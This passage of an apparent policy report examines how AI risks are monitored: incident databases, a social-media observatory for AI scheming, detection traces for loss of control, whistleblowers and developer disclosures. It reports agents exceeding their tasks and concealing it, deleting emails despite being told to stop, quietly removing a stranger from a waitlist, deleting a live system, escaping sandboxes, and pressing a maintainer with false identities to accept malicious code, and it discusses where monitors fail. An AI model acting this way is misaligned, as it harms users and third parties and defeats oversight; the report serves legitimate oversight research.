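Most of these measures miss firms that run open-weight models on their own servers, and a yes in the Census survey doesn't show which model a firm uses. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party ran into this problem in an investigation they began in April 2026. They reported in November that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from, so the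 product's buyers may not know they are using a Chinese model.

Use of Chinese models can be widespread yet hard to measure, because counting known users gives only a minimum. The committees' evidence is more useful for understanding why companies choose these models than for estimating how many do. The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also relied on classified briefings and closed meetings, which outsiders cannot check, and they openly want the government to act against Chinese models.

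Sometimes an incident provides the first evidence that someone is using a model, and it can reveal users that business surveys would miss. The committees cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in September and October used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

### How incident databases fill up

The AI Incident Database gives each event an incident ID and files reports about it under that ID. Its editors use news stories and public submissions, and also search for cases themselves. They added 20 IDs in July 2024, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2024). The pace had risen to about 34 a month by August to October 2025, judging by the 101 IDs listed in Atherton (2025). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 IDs for May to July 2026, or about 49 a month.

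These numbers reflect how fast the editors worked. More than half of the 148 cases are dated before May 2026, including a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a failed earthquake warning from 2023. Atherton also left several late-July cases involving AI agents for the next roundup because the editors had not processed them in time.

The editors' interests also affect the results. While looking into fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through the local press for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 new incidents come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, including 14 of the 25 in the category for political influence. Atherton warns against concluding that Kosovo is the world centre of AI-generated propaganda, and defends the search because it preserved cases that the international press had ignored. That is a good reason to collect them,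 but searching one country more closely than others makes the totals useless for comparing countries.

Media attention creates a similar bias without any decision by an editor. In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, then Meta's director of AI alignment, although she told it to stop. The case has its own ID, but if the user had been less prominent, it would probably have received no press coverage and no database entry.

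The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds possible AI incidents in the news and uses AI to explain why each one qualifies. This is faster than using human editors, but some results are odd. The monitor classified a 5% staff cut at the bank Barclays as an AI incident because the bank's use of AI had contributed to it. Whether job losses belong in the same count as hacked computers depends on how one defines an incident.

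Automated collection can also distort the count of events. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) is a single entry that covers separate cases involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Another OECD entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers a news story about a monthly total of more than 300 incidents. The monitor filed this statistic as an incident. An analyst counting these entries would get two, although the underlying cases number in the hundreds. If the analyst also added in the database that produced the statistic, they could count some cases twice. The OECD warns readers not to treat the entries as its official views.

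### Why more reports may not mean more failures

Four things determine how many incidents end up in a database:

Recorded incidents = uses × failures per use × share that people report × share that the database picks up

The number of reported incidents can rise even when the failure rate falls. Suppose that people give AI agents a million tasks in January, one task in 1,000 goes wrong, and users report 5% of the failures online. A database that includes every report will contain 50 incidents for January. In July, people give the agents 3 million tasks. The agents have improved, so only one task in 1,500 goes wrong, but users are more aware of failures and now report 10% of them. The database will contain 200 incidents for July. The count has quadrupled, although the failure rate has fallen by a third.

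Total harm has still doubled in this example, from 1,000 failures to 2,000, and a government should consider that total when deciding how many investigators to hire. To judge whether new models are less safe than old ones, it needs the failure rate, which can't be calculated without knowing how much the models are used. The Census survey can't provide that figure because it counts firms rather than tasks.

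Tests do give a rate of failure, but often for conditions unlike ordinary use. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes hacking tests from July 2026 in which Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The overall rate of about 8% is not a good estimate for ordinary agent tasks, because the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to find out what they could do.

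### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looks for incidents that never reach the news. Its Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the AI Security Institute, searches the social network X for posts in which people show what an AI system did to them. It mainly looks for scheming, which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't share. It also counts related behaviour that is only covert or only contrary to what the user wants.

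*Scheming in the wild* describes a four-stage method. First, a program collects posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or shock, and include either an image or a link to a shared chat. Next, a cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, discards clearly irrelevant posts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the remaining posts and their screenshots and scores each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 means that the post contains clear evidence and that scheming, or something related to it, is more plausible than a mundane explanation. Finally, the researchers merge reports of the same event and remove experiments. They group posts with similar wording, merge groups that involve the same product and action within 60 days if their texts are similar enough, and check 14 widely shared cases by hand.

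These are the results for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts kept by the first model | 183,420 |
| Reports scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes a more typical case from Australia. A gym member's OpenClaw agent removed somebody else from the waiting list for a popular morning class to get its user a place, without telling the user. It later apologised but could not put the other person back. News-based databases would probably not include such a case, and the Observatory's main achievement is to show that people post hundreds of them.

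The count depends heavily on Claude's scoring. To check it, two experts scored 52 posts, and the researchers compared the scores using a statistic called weighted kappa:

Weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the square of its size, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts scored 0.70 with each other. Claude scored 0.77 against their combined judgement, the highest score among nine models.

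This is a good result, but the researchers chose the 52 posts deliberately, to include every type of behaviour they were looking for and some posts that showed none. In the real data, fewer than one in 200 of the posts that Claude read scored 5 or more. As in the search for hidden data centres, even a tiny error rate matters when true cases are this rare. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to just one in 500 ordinary posts, that would produce about 365 false reports, or two-fifths of the 895. A test on 52 posts is far too small to rule this out. Reading a random sample of the 895 reports and contacting the people who posted them would be a better check.

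Some of the evidence may also be false or incomplete. A user can fake a screenshot or crop out the instruction that caused the behaviour. Links to shared chats are harder to fake, but they don't cover agents working outside a chat window. The researchers told Claude to mark down jokes, advertisements and implausible claims, and they accept that some false reports remain. They compare their data with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report side effects of medicines. No single report proves that a drug is dangerous, but a cluster of similar ones gives the regulator reason to investigate. The comparison is fair as long as readers treat the incidents as leads.

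Incidents rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first model rose from 31,159 to 53,449, a factor of only 1.7. Incidents therefore went from about 21 to about 60 per 10,000 such posts. This is evidence that the increase wasn't simply due to people talking more about scheming. But the rate doesn't correct for how much work people had started giving to agents, which have many more opportunities than a chatbot to delete a file or ignore a rule.

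Later figures come from press reports. According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) gives the same July figure, also from the Observatory, and describes the pace as a record. The record is doubtful because the earlier study had already found 319 incidents in about a month. The total for the year also averages roughly 200 to 230 incidents a month, so June was probably quiet, and part of July's increase may be a return to the spring level.

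The Observatory believes, probably correctly, that it misses most incidents, because someone has to notice the behaviour, recognise it as important and post it on X. Most of the people who did so in 2026 were software developers using AI at work, so the data is weak evidence about AI use by nurses or schoolchildren. Successful scheming is the least likely kind to appear in the data, because the user never notices it. These gaps don't affect the trend if the share of incidents missed stays constant, but a month of news about rogue agents could easily change that share by prompting more people to post screenshots.

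METR's much smaller list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. It scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it concealed. Twenty-five cases involved both, and in five of those the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs. That is mildly reassuring, though an agent that had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to appear on the list.

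### Traces of a system out of control

Posts on X are only one kind of trace that an AI system might leave. In June 2026 researchers at Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, published *Signals in the Noise*, a study of what else outsiders could look for. They interviewed 14 experts in fields such as computer security, human rights investigations and nuclear non-proliferation. The researchers considered two dangers. In the first, an agent escapes from its original environment and acquires money or computing power. In the second, an organisation deploys an agent legitimately, but the agent goes beyond what its operators intended. Their example of the second is an AWS coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage.

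The researchers identified 12 traces and rated each for how feasible it is to monitor and how valuable it would be for detection:

| Feasibility | Value | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Transcripts posted by users; output far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires |
| Medium | High | Network traffic to companies that host models; plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing |
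| Low, or high with a regulator's access | High | Unexpected outside connections, or copies of the system on other machines |
| High | Medium | Purchasing records, budgets and official filings; public code and leaked passwords; incident databases |
| Medium | Medium | Suppliers' security practices; an agent's habitual choice of web domains or cloud companies; unusual chains of decisions |
| Medium | Low | Activity at a speed or for a duration no human could manage |

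The experts had little confidence in the last trace because it is easy to imitate. They had more confidence in what a system produces. An agent would deserve a closer look if it did far more than its task requires, or if it used techniques as sophisticated as a government hacking team's to reach a trivial goal.

The study describes network traffic as the most reliable point of detection currently available, because an advanced agent has to send each step of its reasoning to a model, and a small number of cloud companies host most of the leading ones. The researchers claim that outsiders could monitor this traffic without special access, but their own findings make that hard to believe. They rate the feasibility of monitoring it as only medium and acknowledge that the cloud companies and API providers are the ones who can see it. An agent using an open-weight model on a private machine wouldn't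 need to send this traffic, so it would be as hard to find as the American firms running renamed Chinese models.

The study's overall conclusion, that open sources are not enough on their own, is more cautious and better supported. Open sources can reveal anomalies and help make the case for access to a company's logs, but they cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. *Scheming in the wild* claims that public data could give warnings within minutes, which conflicts with this conclusion less than it seems to. A screenshot may appear within minutes of an event, but it takes much longer to establish that the screenshot is genuine and that the system did what the user claims.

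Nobody has tested the framework against a real case. The researchers say this was impossible because no loss of control of the kind they describe has been confirmed. The ratings are therefore expert judgement. It isn't known how often a harmless agent would leave the same traces, and many ordinary coding agents do more than their users ask. The high rating for posted transcripts is not an independent endorsement of the Observatory, because Tommy Shaffer Shane, who helped develop its method, was the study's expert adviser.

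### Gaps in monitoring after release

Companies with access to the logs have their own problems monitoring deployed AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for CAISI also known as NIST AI 800-4, lists these problems. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report divides monitoring into six areas: whether a system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how well people can understand and use it, whether it resists attacks and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects people on a large scale.

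Each area of monitoring has gaps. Companies struggle to detect drift, the gradual change in how a system performs, partly because a model can respond differently to the same input. Complete logs are hard to assemble because a single request may pass through several companies' servers. Tools that monitor only the system can miss feedback between people and AI, such as when a user starts accepting answers without checking them. Similarly, the Arcadia researchers found that operators who trust a useful agent review its work less carefully and gradually let it make decisions they never meant to hand over. Companies also lack good ways to identify deceptive behaviour, and they share little information about incidents with one another.

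Rao and colleagues found no settled answer to how often a company should check its systems or how much of the checking it can automate. Workshop participants repeatedly asked for guidance on incident monitoring and on field studies, in which researchers observe a system in ordinary use. The report documents these requests but doesn't test any methods, and the workshops took place in April and May 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026.

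It also leaves out the measurement of adoption to keep the subject manageable. A company that followed its categories could record every failure of its system without publishing how many tasks the system had performed. Outsiders could then count the incidents but not calculate their rate. The request volumes that Stein and colleagues want hosts to report would help, especially if hosts reported them separately for agents and chatbots, and at the same intervals as incidents.

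## Employees, whistleblowers and other human sources

People who build AI systems can read logs that outsiders lack, and they also know things that no log contains, such as what their managers plan to build next. In summer 2026, workers at AI companies discussed efforts to develop models that would write down less of their reasoning, which would make the models harder to supervise. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes these discussions through people who took part in them.

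Staff may also be the first to notice dangers in a model that the company uses only internally. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, from late 2025, argues that whistleblowers are probably the only way the public can learn whether a company follows its own voluntary safety rules. This slightly overstates the case because some companies now let in outside assessors, though those assessors also depend on what employees tell them.

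Insiders know who received a warning and ignored it. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told the company's board and the US Federal Trade Commission that the image generator Copilot Designer was producing violent content alongside images of children. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025) write in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* that Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes. Any customer could have discovered the images, but an insider was needed to show that the company already knew about them.

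Outsiders also often need insiders to explain a company's documents. A log can show what an agent did, but an outsider may need help understanding which safeguard should have stopped it. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI assigned a researcher, Tomek Korbak, as METR's main technical contact.

### Kinds of human source

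| Source | Why they talk | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower, who reports a danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it | Conscience, a grievance or sometimes a reward | The law protects them only if it covers the subject of the report, the recipient and the person's job |
| Confidential press source, who informs a journalist on condition of anonymity | To influence a decision or a public debate | They often break a confidentiality agreement, and the journalist's promise doesn't bind the employer |
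| Interviewed employee, who answers an assessor's or inspector's questions | The employer has agreed to it, or a law requires it | They are fairly safe within the agreed limits, if they know what the limits are |
| Surveyed expert, who gives a judgement | Professional interest, or a wish to shape policy | They run little risk if they reveal no secrets |
| Recruited intelligence source, who secretly works for a government | Money, belief or pressure | They may go to prison if caught |

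The same person can move between these roles. An engineer who gets no answer from a regulator may call a newspaper, but will usually lose some legal protection by doing so.

Experts in a survey mostly offer opinions, so even if fourteen of them agree that a danger is likely, a monitor still has no eyewitness account.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have a right to interview staff at the sites they visit, and Scher suggests similar interviews for an AI treaty. He also considers lie detectors. The CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests for all staff, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. A failed test could also ruin an honest person's career, so a monitor should not treat it as evidence of guilt.

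Money can persuade people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes this as a model for AI. Such rewards would work best where a report leads to a large fine. If an engineer warns of an accident before it happens, there may be no fine to share.

### Checking a source's claim

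Suppose an engineer tells a reporter that her company has used an unreleased model internally for six weeks without finishing the safety review it had promised. The reporter first has to separate what the engineer saw from what she heard. If she uses the model every day but knows about the review only from a colleague, she is a direct witness only to the internal use.

The reporter then asks for documents, such as the dated message announcing the model or the form the reviewers should have signed. Taking files out of the company may expose the engineer to more legal risk than talking, so the reporter might ask only to look at them. Even a genuine document can be misleading, since an unsigned form could mean that the review never happened or that the reviewers had switched to a different form.

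A second source is valuable if they learned about the review independently of the first. Another engineer who heard about it in the same lunch conversation adds almost no evidence, but a member of the review team could settle the question.

The engineer's motives matter less than people often assume. If the company has just denied her a promotion, she may exaggerate, but she may also be the only person angry enough to tell the truth. The reporter can use her motive to decide what to check hardest, because a resentful employee is more likely to be wrong about why her boss skipped the review than about when the model arrived.

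Before publishing, the reporter puts the claim to the company, with enough detail and time for a proper answer. If the claim is about internal use, the company might reply that it tests every model before release, which could be true but wouldn't address the claim.

A reporter whose source is an engineer at an AI company has to protect her identity from the first contact, because one email from a work account could expose her. If she shares a review form that only four people could open, publishing it would narrow the company's search to those four. The reporter could describe the form in general terms instead, but readers would have less reason to believe the story. A regulator, by contrast, can demand the form from the company without revealing who mentioned it.

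### OpenAI's exit papers

In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned.

His account was strong even before OpenAI responded. He had first-hand knowledge of the agreement because the company wanted him to sign it, and the document itself could prove him right. Other departing employees would have received similar papers, so reporters could look for separate sources. Although he was critical of OpenAI, he had a financial interest in staying silent.

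Documents confirmed the main points. OpenAI exit papers that the news site Vox obtained in May 2024 gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their shares. OpenAI then announced that it was removing the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024), a Hungarian report quoting the American broadcaster CNBC. The company also released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual, and apologised for not changing the wording sooner.

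OpenAI said in its statement that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, even from people who refused to sign. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's account, because a threat to take $2 million can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. But a report that OpenAI had confiscated shares would have needed more evidence, such as the account of a former employee who had lost some.

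### What the law protects

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

Sayidali and colleagues find that this is still largely true in the United States. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Federal law protects private-sector staff only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of broken laws.

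California's SB 53, a law written for AI companies and in force since January 2026, protects safety warnings about catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An employee who warned that the company's agents might break into another firm's servers could struggle to show that the harm would be that large. Transformer notes that the law also defines employees more narrowly than an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people in the company with the power to act, but does not mention journalists or private assessors such as METR.

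A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, could displace California's law. The office of one of its sponsors says the bill would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (quoted in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply the "substantial and specific" standard to private AI companies. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed. The bill would protect reports made inside or outside the company, and it would stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. It offers no rewards. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, consider it the strongest proposal so far but see significant gaps.

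The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending, after Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called that bill's prospects uncertain on 17 November. Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Grassley's bill has support from both parties, so the change of control need not end it.

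In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Act's original timetable applied this protection from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for such reports in November 2025. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. However, it protects them only when they report a breach of the rules, so someone who sees a serious danger that breaks none of them may face the problem described in the 2024 letter.

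### What companies promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after insiders complained that its confidentiality agreements appeared to require them to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent reports to regulators. Transformer found that the policy was general and lacked specific guarantees. Reports made under the policy go through the company's legal team, which would have to defend OpenAI if the complaint became a lawsuit.

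In late 2025 Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, wanted to know whether Anthropic would also publish statistics on how many employees used its internal channels and what happened to their reports. OpenAI had not promised to publish such statistics. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether anyone uses a company's policy.

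### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI started looking for the source. Its security staff called in three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. On 1 October OpenAI fired all three.

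Balesni and Korbak believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside assessors. Korbak said OpenAI gave him this reason verbally, without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations.

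OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI also told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question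 the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It gave no details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

Balesni says OpenAI's investigators suspected that the leak came from Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher METR had hired to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. Greenblatt denies this. Balesni says he had OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it with him. Balesni and Korbak also say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted chat app. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that the use of Signal was not its only reason for the dismissals.

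Nobody outside the company can decide between these accounts from the public evidence. The written policy and the permission Balesni describes would help, as would the messages, if they still exist. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they protect sources, but they may also have erased the best evidence that he did nothing wrong.

Many critics pointed to OpenAI's history. In April 2024 the company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz thinks such cases justify scepticism about the company's explanation, but accepts that OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little. The earlier case is weak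 evidence about this one, because OpenAI could have fired Aschenbrenner either to punish a critic or to enforce strict secrecy rules.

The companies have good reasons for secrecy. A model's design can be very valuable to a competitor, who may be able to copy it after a single conversation. Anthropic lets METR's staff work inside the company and tells its own employees to share information with them, but it excludes model architectures because of the risk of leaks. This suggests that OpenAI's concern about the same kind of information is more than an excuse to avoid scrutiny. Spying is also a risk. The Free Press Journal reports that police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI.

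Assessors need confidentiality too, because a company will show them less if it expects them to leak. But employees have to know the rules before they talk, so Anthropic's named exclusions are more useful to them than a general duty to protect sensitive information. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three researchers still objected that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Mowshowitz agrees with them but welcomes the agreements as a first step.

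The effect on the remaining staff is harder to establish. In an October post quoted by Formosa Deportiva (2026), which reprinted a CNBC article, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. This is plausible, but it comes second-hand from someone in a dispute with OpenAI. A confidential survey of employees would be better evidence, particularly if the assessors ran it.

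### Who speaks, and what silence means

People who speak publicly are rarely typical of their company. Wang guessed that she and the 1,385 others who signed a petition for slower AI development made up about 8–10% of staff at the leading developers. The rest may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the petition. A monitor who interviewed only signatories would probably overestimate how alarmed the staff are overall. Interviewing only people chosen by the company's press office would probably have the opposite effect.

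Even a senior researcher sees only part of a company and may know little about its competitors. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a widely read warning about the dangers of AI. Days earlier, METR's public report on OpenAI's agents had made a strong impression on him. He could describe first-hand what his colleagues feared, but his warning did not independently confirm METR's account of what OpenAI's agents had done.

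Cortese and colleagues quote a 2007 report from the National Whistleblower Center, which found that whistleblowers detected 43% of fraud cases in private corporations and professional auditors detected 19%. The center campaigns for whistleblowers, and its percentages cover only fraud that somebody detected. They support having a reporting channel, but they don't show what share of problems it would reveal.

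Silence is informative only when many people would know about a problem and could safely report it. Suppose each person who knows about a dangerous internal project has a 3% chance of speaking out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one speaks out is about 26% if ten people know (1 − 0.97¹⁰) and about 95% if a hundred know. Silence would therefore be weak evidence against a project known to ten people but fairly strong evidence against one known to a hundred.

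In practice, employees' decisions are connected, because one dismissal can frighten everyone. If a dismissal reduced each person's chance of speaking from 3% to 1%, the chance of hearing from at least one of the hundred would fall from 95% to 63%. A monitor unaware of the dismissal would then be too reassured by the silence.

One remedy is to ask employees directly. Scher proposes that companies under an AI treaty regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each declaring that no forbidden research is under way or planned. An employee willing to keep quiet might still refuse to sign a lie, and an unexplained refusal would give inspectors a reason to ask questions. The inspectors should choose who signs, because the company could pick people who know nothing about the forbidden research.

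## What developers disclose and what they let assessors see

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how it trained the model, how the model did in tests and what safeguards surround it. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover dangers across the company, including those from models that only its staff use. In both, the developer describes itself and chooses the tests, settings and most of the wording.

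### Reading a system card

Readers should first check the settings used for each result. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests safety at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, because most use happens there. It tests ability at the highest setting to find an upper bound. Both choices are sensible, but a reader who combines the results may wrongly conclude that OpenAI has shown the models to be safe at their most capable setting. OpenAI also reports that the models do not reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which it wrote and applied itself.

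Some disclosures contain very little information. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers item by item, gives OpenAI zero in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* for explaining how it acquires training data. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models from 2025, mentions public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and trainers, a description that would fit almost any large language model.

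Developers also answer questionnaires. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside testers had added "an additional layer of validation for key risks" and that it reports their findings "where possible and relevant", though OpenAI decides what is relevant. Its answers in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a voluntary scheme, repeat the same phrases, so they aren't separate evidence. The survey adds the useful detail that testers of o3 received early versions as well as release candidates.

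### What the laws require

Three laws now make some of this disclosure compulsory:

| Law | To the public | To the authorities | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation on request, including parameters and training compute; for the largest models, serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | January 2026 |
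| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois also has frontier safety rules. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall below both the EU and California thresholds.

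The most useful disclosures go to officials. The EU's AI Office can ask for the parameter count and training compute that OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report, and California receives assessments of models that only a company's staff can use. Outside researchers don't see this information, and California will publish only combined, anonymous information about incidents, starting in 2027. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish in California, but they must describe what they removed and why.

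These laws mostly require statements from developers and don't require an outsider to repeat the tests behind them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result, and concludes that someone independent has to see the confidential evidence.

### Does Claude lead a quarter of Anthropic's research?

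In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. The company acknowledges that it defined the index and used its own models to rate the work. "Leads" includes work that people supervise, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude does a quarter of the research unsupervised.

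A share also depends on the unit used to calculate it. If Claude leads 26 tasks that take an hour each and people lead 74 that take ten hours each, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours. Readers would need to know which unit the index uses before comparing it with anything else.

The rating model could also have made errors, but they probably don't explain most of the rise if Anthropic used the same model and definition in February and August. If the model misjudged a tenth of the tasks Claude led and a tenth of those it didn't, a true share of 20% would appear as 26% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%). But the same error rate would have produced a figure of at least 10% in February, when Anthropic reported under 1%. The remaining doubt is about borderline cases, which were probably rare in February, when Claude led almost nothing, and may have been common by August.

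To check this, an assessor could have people rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's ratings, but this would require the company's internal records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's claims from February, drew on evidence the public cannot see, including five passages Anthropic had redacted from an earlier report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This evidence helps an assessor find weak arguments, but the drafts and answers still come from the company. A sample of the raw records would be better evidence for a percentage. METR published its review of the equivalent chapter of Anthropic's August report on 5 November.

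### What each level of access can support

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how far others can rely on the result:

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Usually weeks; several versions of a model through an API, and some internal information about that system | The auditor found no evidence that the system can help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need better elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
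| 2. Moderate | Months; some access to model internals, samples of logs and training data, compute records, and interviews across departments | The company's tests can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| 3. High | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
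| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is obeying agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. As of January 2026, when it was written, level 3 was at best very difficult and level 4 was infeasible. Some of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would be natural candidates to carry out these audits. Still, the table is useful to anyone reading an audit, because it shows what evidence each conclusion needs.

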